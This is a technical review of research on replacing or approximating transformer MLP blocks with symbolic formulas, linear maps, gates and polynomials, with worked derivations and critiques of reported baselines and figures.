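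The other reason applies only to surrogates. Tan and colleagues fitted each block's equations independently, using inputs recorded from the intact model. Once a surrogate replaces layer 9, later blocks receive slightly different inputs, so the equations for layer 10 have to work on data that differ from their training sample. Their errors shift the inputs to layer 11 further, and so on through layer 18. Fitting the equations in order, with the earlier surrogates in place, would train each set on the inputs it will receive. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their selection method doesn't find the best combination.

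PCA compression alone, with the original blocks kept, did almost the same as the equations for one to three blocks, but worse as the number grew. At ten blocks, it worsened the result by 58.7 points, about three times as much as the equations did and well above the 40.8 points from removing the blocks. Tan and colleagues describe the losses from PCA and the equations as nearly identical at most settings, but that is true only up to three blocks.

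The short formula may have this advantage over the original block because the block was trained on full inputs. When compression sets 1,504 of the 1,536 directions to their average values, the block receives an input unlike any in its training data, and its thousands of gates may respond in ways that do not suit the real token. A formula fitted to the block's normal outputs can compensate for the missing information.

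Suppose we add a squared term to the earlier example, so that the block computes 3b + b². The correct output is then 4 when b = 1 and −2 when b = −1. PCA sets b to 0, so the block returns 0, with an average squared error of (16 + 4)/2 = 10. A formula fitted to the correct outputs can't recover b either, but it returns their average, 1, which reduces the error to (9 + 9)/2 = 9. This advantage grows as the block curves more strongly along the discarded directions.

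This explanation assumes that PySR fitted the equations to the block's outputs on full inputs, which Tan and colleagues' description does not make clear. If the targets came from compressed inputs instead, the equations could not have learned this correction. They might still perform better because short formulas tend to be smoother than the block and react less to unusual inputs. That would matter more with every block replaced, since each replacement moves the inputs further from normal.

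In either case, the PCA condition does not measure the least damage possible with 32 inputs and 8 outputs, because the equations used the same inputs and outputs and did better. Some of the damage that Tan and colleagues attribute to compression therefore comes from running the original block on inputs it was not trained for.

### Speed and memory

The equations take almost no time to run. With ten blocks replaced, the model processed text 28.8% faster, compared with 30.5% faster when those blocks were removed. The three replacements in the first version made it 8.3% faster.

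Replacing one block saved 158 MB, which is 41.3 million weights at four bytes each (counting a megabyte as 2^20 bytes), so the benchmark ran the model with 32-bit weights. People usually run such models at 16 bits or fewer, which would reduce the saving in megabytes by half or more but leave the percentage about the same.

Tan and colleagues timed passes over 1,024 tokens on an Nvidia A100, with the cache that normally speeds up text generation switched off. The results show how fast the model processes a passage. The gain might be different when the model writes text one token at a time, because the processor then spends more of its time fetching weights from memory.

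They argue that the modified Qwen model remains on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity, meaning that no model they tested is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Their own figures support this only for up to four replaced blocks:

| Model | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, intact | 10.79 | 4,719 |
| 4 blocks replaced | 13.34 | 5,181 |
| 5 blocks replaced | 14.21 | 5,302 |
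| 7 blocks replaced | 17.17 | 5,578 |
| 10 blocks replaced | 30.52 | 6,053 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 14.21 | 6,048 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 14.80 | 6,873 |

Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has the same perplexity as the variant with five replaced blocks and is 14% faster. It is also faster and has lower perplexity than the variants with six to nine replaced blocks. The ten-block variant is 0.1% faster than Llama-3.2-1B but has more than twice its perplexity. TinyLlama is faster than the ten-block variant and has lower perplexity.

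The timings may slightly understate Qwen's speed relative to the other models. Tan and colleagues carried over the other models' figures from the first version of the paper, in which the intact Qwen model ran at 4,879 tokens per second instead of 4,719. Raising the speeds of all the Qwen variants by this 3% difference would put the ten-block variant clearly ahead of Llama, but the five-block variant would still be about 10% slower than Llama at the same perplexity.

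The perplexities are not directly comparable either, because model families split text into tokens differently. If another model used 10% more tokens than Qwen for the same passage, each token would cover less text and be easier to predict on average. That model would need a perplexity of about 11.2 to predict the passage as well as a Qwen variant with a perplexity of 14.21. Its speed in tokens per second would also overstate how fast it processes text. Measuring loss per character and speed in characters per second would avoid both problems.

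Qwen2.5-0.5B would be a better comparison because it uses the same tokens as the 1.5B model. Astroautomata lists models from 0.5B upwards among those benchmarked, but the tables in both versions of the paper leave out the 0.5B model.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not compete with established ways of making models faster, such as storing the weights at lower precision. They suggest it might suit a model used for a single narrow task, where speed matters more than general ability, but they did not test such a model.

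### Missing controls and unpublished equations

The experiment has no linear control. A least-squares fit from the same 32 inputs to the same 8 outputs would need only 8 × 32 + 8 = 264 constants and would take seconds to compute, against about 20 minutes for each symbolic formula. It could well match the equations. A formula with a complexity of 30 has room for a weighted sum of at most seven variables, while a linear map can use all 32. If it did match them, the nonlinear terms that PySR searched for would be contributing nothing to the model's predictions. (Linear replacements of whole blocks, without the compression, do well in some layers of other models.)

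The mean-output baseline is also missing. The surrogate adds the block's average output m_out whatever the equations return, so this average probably accounts for some of the 21% recovered at layer 15, and could account for nearly all of it.

Tan and colleagues also fitted and tested the equations only on Wikipedia text, and they warn that performance may be worse on other text. The detailed results in their appendices include no R² for the equations, so it is unclear how closely the equations predict even the eight numbers they were fitted to.

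The paper prints many equations for the physics problems, but neither version prints any for the language model. A reader can't tell from the paper whether these equations are short, whether different layers share a form, or whether they contain anything more than a weighted sum. Astroautomata includes the first version's fitted models for layers 7, 14 and 21 as files that Python can load with an older version of SymTorch. Anyone who installs that version can extract the 24 formulas and see which of the 32 inputs each one uses.

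## Replacing blocks of GPT-2 and Pythia with one matrix

The simplest surrogate whose output still depends on its input is a linear map:

y = Wx + b

Balogh fitted such maps to the MLP blocks of six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Two are versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and four are Pythia models. These maps don't use PCA compression, so W acts on every entry of x. In GPT-2 Medium, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, W and b contain about 1.05 million numbers, an eighth of the 8.4 million in the block.

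Balogh recorded each block's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and computed W and b by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. With one input and data centred on zero, the fitted weight is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

Balogh set λ to 0.01. If Σx² is 100, the penalty makes no practical difference. If Σx² is only 0.001, because the input hardly varies, the penalty shrinks the weight to an eleventh of what it would otherwise be. The penalty keeps the fit from putting large weights on directions with almost no data.

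### The cost of replacing one block

Balogh replaced one block at a time, left the rest of the model alone and measured the rise in perplexity.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
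| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

Replacing any single MLP block of GPT-2 Large with a matrix raises perplexity only slightly. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase is less than 4% for each of layers 7 to 15, but replacing the first block raises perplexity from 17.7 to about 108. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers with an increase of less than 4%. The table contradicts this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, although Balogh tested only a few of their layers and may have missed some with smaller increases.

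Balogh suspects that the difference between the families comes from how they arrange attention and the MLP block. In GPT-2, attention adds its output to the vector before the MLP block processes it. In Pythia, attention and the MLP block process the same vector in parallel, which may require the MLP block to do more nonlinear computation. The families also differ in their training data and in how they encode word order, and Balogh did not run an experiment to separate these possible causes.

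Balogh's tables don't show the effect of skipping the block entirely, so a small loss in performance could mean that the matrix reproduces the block or that the block hardly matters. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured some of the missing baselines for the last layer of Mistral 7B. Removing its MLP block raised perplexity by 3.05. Replacing the entire layer, including attention, with a linear map raised it by only 1.71, so the map reproduces something useful. Replacing the MLP block with its average output raised perplexity by 4.51, which shows that substituting a constant can be worse than removing the block.

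A block isn't necessarily close to linear just because replacing it with a matrix barely changes perplexity. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports the R² of the best linear map for every block of the smallest GPT-2. It is 0.996 for block 2 but only 0.22 to 0.40 for blocks 5 to 9 (counting from zero), so a matrix misses most of the variation in those middle blocks' outputs. Balogh calls the middle layers of the larger GPT-2 models near-linear because replacing them barely changes perplexity. If they resemble the small model's middle layers, it would be more accurate to say that the rest of the model depends little on their nonlinear part.

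A matrix with a high R² can also raise perplexity a lot. In llama-160m, a small model with SwiGLU blocks, a matrix explained 96% of the variance in the first block's output but raised perplexity by 76 from a baseline of 41. R² gives the most weight to the outputs that vary most. In block 2 of the small GPT-2, nearly all of the R² of 0.996 comes from one output direction with enormous variance, and the median R² of the individual outputs is 0.16. *Faithful to What?* (2025) makes the general point that the best linear approximation of a network may leave out the components that make the network accurate.

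Linearity scores for whole layers are even easier to misread. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found a score of 0.99 between the vectors before and after a layer, but the score fell when they subtracted the residual stream. Suppose the stream has a variance of 10,000 and a layer adds an unrelated vector with a variance of 25. Predicting that the layer changes nothing would then give an R² of 0.9975, even if no linear map could predict any of what the layer added.

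### A gate that chooses for each token

Balogh also tried keeping both the matrix and the original block, with a small classifier, the gate, to choose between them for each token. The smallest version computes one weighted sum of the block's input and picks the matrix if the result is above a threshold. To train it, Balogh measured

δ = loss with the matrix − loss with the full block

at tens of thousands of positions. Positions with δ at or below the median served as examples where the matrix is good enough, and the others as examples that need the full block.

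The gates are poor classifiers. In GPT-2 Medium, their AUC (the probability that a gate ranks a random "matrix" position above a random "full block" position) is between 0.54 and 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They still sent 25% to 56% of GPT-2's tokens to the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

The distribution of δ explains this. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ is 0.003 and the 95th percentile is 0.45. Only the few positions with a large δ matter to the loss. Most positions near the median have a δ of almost zero, so which side the gate puts them on makes no difference to the loss, but each such mistake still counts fully against the AUC.

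With a distribution like this, even a random choice would look good. If a gate sends 40% of tokens to the matrix at random, it should incur about 40% of the total loss increase, which for a layer that costs 1.6% is about 0.6%. A fair test of the gate is whether it beats that. Balogh's figures for layer 0 allow the comparison in four models, on the assumption that the damage simply adds up across tokens:

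| Model | Matrix for all tokens | Share sent to the matrix | Expected cost of a random choice | Cost with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | +1.77% | 53.5% | +0.9% | +0.43% |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | 18.0% | +2.9% | +1.57% |
| Pythia-410M | +9.5% | 34.9% | +3.2% | +1.29% |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | 8.2% | +2.0% | +0.13% |

The gates cut the expected damage by about half in the first two models and by more in the others, so they detect to some extent when the block is needed.

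Balogh first thought the gate separated function words such as "the" from content words, and tested the idea by listing 221 tokens that seemed to need the full block at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. A token made the list if its average δ exceeded 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. Of the 149 listed tokens that appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still met the standard, and the matrix now did better than the block for 40. The correlation between a token's average δ in the two samples was 0.041. On LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels, it was −0.062.

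Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context and not on the token. The lists failed, but they may have been too noisy to settle the question. One occurrence with a δ of 0.6 and nine with a δ of zero are enough to put a token on the list, and about one position in twenty has a δ above 0.45, so many tokens probably got there by luck. Selecting only tokens with high averages also lowers the expected correlation. A second test supports Balogh more directly. At the last layer, a gate that used only what context had added to the token's vector had an AUC of 0.605, against 0.609 for the full gate and 0.567 for one that used only the token's embedding. But the embedding-only gate was still well above chance, given that the best gate reached only 0.609.

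Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, make the same kind of choice for each neuron. They found that about 65% of a neuron's inputs fall within a fifth of its input range, so they replaced the activation function with a straight line there and recomputed the neurons whose inputs fell outside. When they instead used a straight line everywhere in Falcon-7B, its accuracy on LAMBADA dropped from 75% to zero.

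### Whether the original blocks did harm

Balogh claims that some of GPT-2 Medium's nonlinear blocks were "actively harmful". The main evidence is an experiment that replaced the blocks in layers 10 to 13 with fixed matrices and then trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 22.98 to 27.09 after the replacement, but fell to 20.64 after 2,000 training steps, 10.2% below the original model's.

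GPT-2's original training data did not include Wikipedia, so training on it should lower perplexity on Wikipedia whatever happens to the blocks. Balogh therefore also fine-tuned a model with its blocks intact. The perplexities below follow from the percentages Balogh reports:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.98 | – |
| Original blocks, fine-tuned | 19.58 | −14.8% |
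| Four matrices, fine-tuned for longer | 19.88 | −13.5% |
| Four matrices with gates, fine-tuned | 19.00 | −17.3% |

The model with only matrices ended up slightly worse than the model that kept its blocks, which suggests that the blocks were not harmful.

Only the gated version beat the control, and it still contains the original blocks. Its gates blend the outputs of the matrix and the block, with an average weight of 64% on the matrix. It also has 262,000 extra parameters, which Balogh trained on their own for 3,000 further steps. Balogh describes the control as having the same compute budget, but if that budget covers only the first phase of training, the gated version was also trained for longer. The result shows that a blend of matrix and block can do slightly better than the block alone after training on the same kind of text, but not that the block was making the model worse before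 that training.

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* supports the same conclusion with a similar control. Replacing the small GPT-2's second block with a matrix and fine-tuning for 200 steps brought perplexity to 6.9 points below the untouched model's. Fine-tuning the original block for the same number of steps lowered it by 20.7 points.

Balogh's other evidence involves no fine-tuning of the model. At 4 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium, the best gate gave a lower perplexity than the full block, but the largest reduction was 0.10%. Balogh tried four kinds of gate per layer and evaluated them on 12,000 tokens, so reductions this small may be due to chance.

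The fine-tuned models also got worse at predicting other text. Perplexity on LAMBADA rose by 38.6% with the matrices and by 19.7% with the gates. Balogh plausibly attributes this to the training on Wikipedia, but gives no LAMBADA figure for the control, which could confirm it.

### Linear replacements in newer models

Balogh's models all have ordinary MLP blocks. SwiGLU blocks are harder to replace with one matrix. Even if a straight line replaced SiLU, each neuron would still multiply two linear functions of the input, so its output would be quadratic. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gets an exactly linear form by fixing the gate values at those computed for one input, but each input then has its own matrix.

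A single fixed matrix seems to fit these blocks badly. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports an R² of 0.04 to 0.07 for two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B. Replacing one of the two with a single layer raised perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8, or 15% to 26%.

Most work on larger models replaces attention as well. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) removes consecutive layers and multiplies the output of the last MLP block before them by a matrix chosen to compensate for their absence. This matrix can be merged into that block's W_down, so it adds no weights. Llama 3 8B kept about 90% of its average benchmark accuracy after a quarter of its layers were replaced this way, but its perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.1 to between 15.9 and 20.2, depending on how the matrix was fitted.

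Removing the same share of layers without substituting a matrix gave a perplexity of 2,217 but kept 82.5% of the accuracy, so benchmark accuracy evidently misses much of the damage. The better matrix reverses 99% of the damage as measured by perplexity, but 75% as measured by loss. The result also depends on the text used to fit the matrix. A least-squares matrix kept 80% of the accuracy when fitted on ordinary web pages and 90% when fitted on instructions and answers.

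The MLP blocks appear to be the hard part. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, compared several changes to eight layers of Mistral 7B, using the average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

| Change to eight layers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.2% |
| Linear maps for attention only | 70.0% |
| Linear maps for whole layers | 59.4% |
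| Whole layers removed | 56.2% |

Linear maps could replace attention with almost no loss, but for whole layers they recovered less than a quarter of the loss from removal. Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026), in *From Layers to Submodules*, fitted separate linear maps to attention and MLP blocks in ten models and also found that the MLP maps had to be much larger. They used matrices of rank 256 for attention and rank 4,096 for the MLP blocks. A rank of 256 means that 256 numbers carry all the information from input to output. With a quarter of both kinds of block replaced, the models kept 84.6% of their accuracy, and their perplexity rose to 2.42 times its original value. With the best earlier methods they tested, which include ReplaceMe, the models kept 81.6% of their accuracy and perplexity rose to 4.34 times its original value.

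Errors also compound, as they did for Tan and colleagues' equations. When Salfati replaced five layers of Mistral 7B one after another, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151.

Sehanobish, Kim and colleagues (2026) report much better results for Qwen3-8B in *Rationally Linearized MLPs*. With the last eight MLP blocks replaced, the model scored 71.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 73.0% for the original. However, the "linearized" blocks apply a matrix to nonlinear features of the input, so they are not linear in x. The researchers also trained the modified model to imitate the original.

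### What a formula has to beat

An equation such as y = 0.4z_1 + 0.1 sin(z_3) might match a block well only because of its linear term. The sine counts as a discovery about the block only if the equation outperforms the best linear map from the same inputs, on text that neither was fitted to. Tan and colleagues did not make this comparison.

The linear map in this comparison has to be the exact solution. For the second block of the small GPT-2, *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports an R² of 0.95 for the exact solution, but only about 0.25 for a linear layer trained with 3,000 steps of gradient descent. Compared with that undertrained layer, almost any formula would have seemed to capture important nonlinear structure.

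The same paper keeps the best matrix fixed and adds 16 nonlinear terms, each the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Across 36 blocks in three models, the median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. More strongly nonlinear blocks did not gain more. In most blocks, a few products don't make up for what the matrix misses, which is discouraging for short formulas.

A researcher who looked only at R² would have discarded the products in a few early blocks where they substantially improved perplexity. In the first block of llama-160m, the products raised R² by only 0.002 but cut the increase in perplexity caused by the replacement from 76 points to 43.

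A full matrix is too large to read even if it passes every test of behaviour, but some blocks allow something much shorter. In block 2 of the small GPT-2, a matrix of rank 1 achieves at least 90% of the full matrix's R². It has the form

y = b + u (v · x)

which measures the input along one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another, u. A person who knew what v and u stood for could read that formula. It would describe the one direction that dominates the block's variance, and almost nothing else the block does.

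## Polynomials computed from a block's weights

A matrix fitted to recorded activations, as in Balogh's experiments, depends on the text run through the model. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead compute the best linear or quadratic approximation of a block from its weights. They assume the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with a known mean and covariance. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. They hope the polynomial will reflect what the network learned rather than the quirks of one dataset.

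### Deriving the best linear map

Take an ordinary block with activation function φ, and write y_i for the weighted sum that enters neuron i. The least-squares linear map has the slope matrix

A = Cov(f(x), x) Cov(x)⁻¹

where f(x) is the block's output. The only difficult part is the covariance between each activation φ(y_i) and each input x_j. Stein's lemma gives it. If Y and X are jointly Gaussian, then

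Cov(φ(Y), X) = Cov(Y, X) E[φ′(Y)]

where E means the average and φ′ is the slope of φ.

The proof has two steps. Joint Gaussianity means that X = a + bY + ε, where b = Cov(Y, X)/Var(Y) and ε is independent of Y. It follows that Cov(φ(Y), X) = b Cov(φ(Y), Y). Now let Y have mean m, variance s² and density p. A Gaussian density satisfies (y − m)p(y) = −s²p′(y), so integration by parts gives

Cov(φ(Y), Y) = ∫ φ(y)(y − m)p(y) dy = s² ∫ φ′(y)p(y) dy = s² E[φ′(Y)]

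Multiplying by b cancels s² and leaves the lemma. (Belrose and Rigg print it for E[φ(y_i)x_j] instead of the covariance, which is correct only if x_j has mean zero.)

Applied to every neuron and input, the lemma gives Cov(f(x), x) = W_out D W_in Cov(x), where D is a diagonal matrix of the average slopes E[φ′(y_i)]. The covariance of the inputs then cancels:

A = W_out D W_in

The best linear map is therefore the block with each activation function replaced by a straight line that has the function's average slope. ReLU has slope 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, so a neuron that is active on 30% of inputs gets a slope of 0.3.

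### One neuron at a time

A single ReLU neuron whose input z is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) has an average output of 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and an average squared output of 0.5, so its output variance is 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. The neuron is active half the time, so the best-fitting line is 0.399 + 0.5z. This line has a variance of 0.25, so it explains 0.25/0.341, or 73%, of the output's variance.

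To find the best quadratic, add a multiple of z² − 1, which is uncorrelated with z under a standard normal distribution and has a variance of 2. Its covariance with the neuron's output is 0.798 − 0.399 = 0.399, so its coefficient is 0.399/2 = 0.199. The quadratic is

0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z²

The new term explains a further 0.399²/2 = 0.080 of the variance, which brings the total to 0.330/0.341, or 97%.

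A cubic term would add nothing here. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the odd part of ReLU is exactly z/2, which the linear term already contains. *SPA* (2026), a paper on running language models on encrypted data, uses the same identity for SiLU and for GELU, the smooth version of ReLU that GPT-2 uses.

For Gaussian inputs, the best quadratic approximation to a whole block comes from replacing each activation function with its own best quadratic in y_i. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the one-variable version of this result. It extends to the block because, for a fixed value of y_i, the average of any quadratic in x is a quadratic in y_i. The error left by a neuron's quadratic is therefore uncorrelated with every quadratic in x, so no other quadratic could reduce it.

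Belrose and Rigg take a longer route and treat every product x_i x_j as an extra input to a linear regression. They then need averages of the form E[g(X)Y₁Y₂] for jointly Gaussian variables. If Y₁ = α₁ + β₁X + ε₁ and Y₂ = α₂ + β₂X + ε₂, with both ε terms independent of X, multiplying out gives

E[g(X)Y₁Y₂] = β₁β₂ E[g(X)X²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁) E[g(X)X] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂)) E[g(X)]

The published formula multiplies α₁α₂ by Cov(ε₁, ε₂) instead of adding the two, which appears to be a mistake. If g always equals 1, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the same standard normal variable, independent of X, then the true average is 1. But α₁ and α₂ are both 0, so the published formula gives 0.

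### Gated units

A gated neuron computes φ(Y)Z, where Y is the gate sum and Z the up sum. Its average output follows directly from Stein's lemma:

E[φ(Y)Z] = E[Z] E[φ(Y)] + Cov(Y, Z) E[φ′(Y)]

With several inputs, the lemma makes the best linear slope equal to the average gradient. For a gated neuron with gate weights w_gate and up weights w_up, this is

E[φ′(Y)Z] w_gate + E[φ(Y)] w_up

Suppose Y and Z are independent standard normals and φ is SiLU. Then E[φ′(Y)Z] is 0 and E[φ(Y)] is 0.207, so the best linear approximation is 0.207Z. The best quadratic is 0.207Z + 0.5YZ. The same calculation for a ReLU neuron that is rarely active, with an input of mean −2 and variance 1, completes the comparison:

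| Neuron | Variance explained by the best linear map | By the best quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, active on half of inputs | 73% | 97% |
| ReLU, active on 2.3% of inputs | 9% | 35% |
| SiLU-gated, with independent gate and up sums | 12% | 82% |

The last row agrees with the finding that single matrices fit TinyLlama's SwiGLU blocks poorly. The middle row points to a limit of quadratics. A neuron that responds only to something rare has a response curve that is nearly flat and then bends sharply, which a parabola cannot match.

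*nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) also turns a network's weights into polynomials. It uses Taylor expansions, which match the activation function only near zero. For example, the second-order expansion of SiLU, z/2 + z²/4, gives 6 at z = 4, where the true value is 3.93. The method therefore requires constraining the network's weights during training, which rules out most existing language models.

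### Results on handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested their polynomials on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit. The closed-form linear map extends to such a mixture, but the quadratic required too much computation. The 784 pixels have 307,720 squares and pairwise products, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Instead, they started from the quadratic for standard normal inputs and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The squared error has no local minima where gradient descent could get stuck, so the mistake in the printed formula should not have affected the result.

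At the end of training, the quadratic explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Belrose and Rigg measured this on samples from the mixture rather than on the real digit images, though people find the two hard to tell apart.

They also measured how the fit of both approximations changed during training. The share of variance that the linear map missed began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the share missed by the quadratic stayed nearly constant. They conclude that the network learned mostly linear features first and then mostly quadratic ones. Both approximations improved in the first few hundred steps, as if the network were becoming simpler, but this improvement did not appear when they compared predicted probabilities instead of variance.

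In their other test, they attacked the network by removing from every image the ten input directions on which the linear map depends. They found these directions with singular value decomposition and ranked them by importance. Removing four brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten left it close to guessing, although people could still read the digits. The linear map was bound to fail, because its output no longer depended on the image. The ReLU network could have used other directions, so its failure shows that the linear map had found the ones it relied on. This is evidence about behaviour outside the training data, which a high R² cannot provide.

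These tests used a network with one hidden layer and ten outputs, not a language model. The researchers chose MNIST partly because a mixture of Gaussians describes it well.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

If the inputs are not Gaussian, the formulas still produce a polynomial, but it may not be the best one. Rare, extreme inputs cause the most error because a square grows faster than the function it approximates. At z = 10, the quadratic for the ReLU neuron returns 25.1 instead of 10.

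If one input in a thousand is +10 or −10, with equal probability, and the others are standard normal, the variance explained by the quadratic falls from 97% to 38%. The variance explained by the straight line falls only from 73% to 71%, so the line becomes the better approximation. The very large activations in the early blocks of many language models could have this effect.

Measurements differ on how close real activations are to Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the vectors that enter MLP blocks as roughly Gaussian with a few extreme outliers. *DartQuant* (2025) reports heavier tails, closer to those of a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than a Gaussian. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B failed a test of normality, but it lists six layers that passed, which would leave 26 failures.

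A neuron's input can be close to Gaussian even when the entries it sums are not, because a weighted sum of many entries tends towards a Gaussian unless a few entries dominate. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measured the neurons' inputs in a model with 3,072 neurons per block. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a Gaussian, rose from 0.03 before training to about 55 in the first block, though the median over all blocks was 0.5. These figures are indirect evidence, because they describe the spread across neurons for one token, while the derivation concerns how each neuron's input varies across tokens. They still suggest that the first block is the least suitable for a Gaussian approximation.

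Wu and colleagues describe a possible correction. They track a network's activations with cumulants, a series of statistics whose first two give the mean and covariance. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. But the results are for networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. When the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive, Belrose and Rigg recommend starting from their polynomial and training it on samples of the real inputs. The result is another fitted surrogate, which depends on the sample as the others do.

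### Polynomials fitted to GPT-2

A later experiment did use a language model, but it fitted polynomials to activations instead of deriving them from weights. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) subtracted the best linear map from the output of blocks in the smallest GPT-2 and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder. The fits used 50 PCA directions as inputs and covered the 10% of tokens with the largest remainder. On new tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Fitting each cluster of tokens separately did no better.

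The results for high degrees are weak evidence about the blocks. Balogh used 70% of about 10,000 tokens for fitting, and a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients for each output, so overfitting was almost inevitable. The quadratic has only 1,326 coefficients, so its failure in layer 9 is better evidence, but it used only 50 of the 768 input directions, while a quadratic derived from the weights would use them all. The test was also harder than the one on MNIST, because Balogh had already removed the linear part and picked the most nonlinear tokens.

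Balogh's explanation is that the blocks work more like switches than smooth curves. In layer 11, one neuron is active on 11% of tokens and is almost never active together with any of seven others that are usually on. A classifier given only whether eight selected neurons were on or off identified the quarter of tokens that most needed nonlinear processing with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% when given exact activations. These results give the explanation only limited support, because a classifier that always answered "no" would score 75%. The pattern of one neuron opposing a group was also absent from GPT-2 Medium and Large.

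### Blocks that are exactly quadratic

Some blocks need no approximation. A bilinear layer is a gated block without the gate's nonlinearity:

f(x) = W_down( W_gate x ⊙ W_up x )

Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, so every output is exactly a quadratic in x, for all inputs and not just Gaussian ones. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to read such a layer. They choose an output direction u, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5, and collect the weights into a symmetric matrix Q for which

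u · f(x) = xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The vectors v are the eigenvectors of Q and the numbers λ are its eigenvalues. Each term squares the input's component along one eigenvector and multiplies the result by a constant. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so a reader can study them one at a time.

The simplest example is the product x₁x₂. Its matrix has 0 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are ½ and −½:

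x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

The two squares cancel if only x₁ is present, but the first square is larger if both inputs are present and positive. A pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs and similar sizes can therefore work as an AND gate.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature responds to words such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words when the sentiment so far is negative, as in "not bad". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The sum of the two corresponding terms correlates at 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 counting only inputs on which the feature is active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

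On MNIST, the eigenvectors can be displayed as images. For the digit 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. Keeping a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The clean images depended on adding noise during training. Without it, the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge.

In a harder test with a known answer, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network to recognise images that resembled either a hidden target image or its negative. The leading eigenvector, computed from the weights alone, reproduced the target. The task suited the method unusually well, because (v · x)² is the same for an image and its negative.

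Exact polynomials also allow networks to be compared over all inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define a similarity score for polynomial networks, computed from their weights. The score uses a Gaussian to weight the differences between two networks' functions, but it equals 1 only if the functions match on every input, up to a positive factor. They trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. The score detected the change, while comparing outputs on ordinary pictures missed it.

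### Too many coefficients to read

An exact quadratic can still be far too long. With 1,536 inputs there are 1,536 × 1,537/2 = 1,180,416 squares and products. The linear terms and the constant bring each output to 1,181,953 coefficients, and all 1,536 outputs together need

1,536 × 1,181,953 = 1,815,479,808

coefficients, or about 1.8 billion. This is 44 times the 41.3 million weights of a block in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Leaving the quadratic in the form of three matrices keeps it at 41.3 million, which is no shorter than the original block. A cubic would need more than 600 million coefficients for each output.

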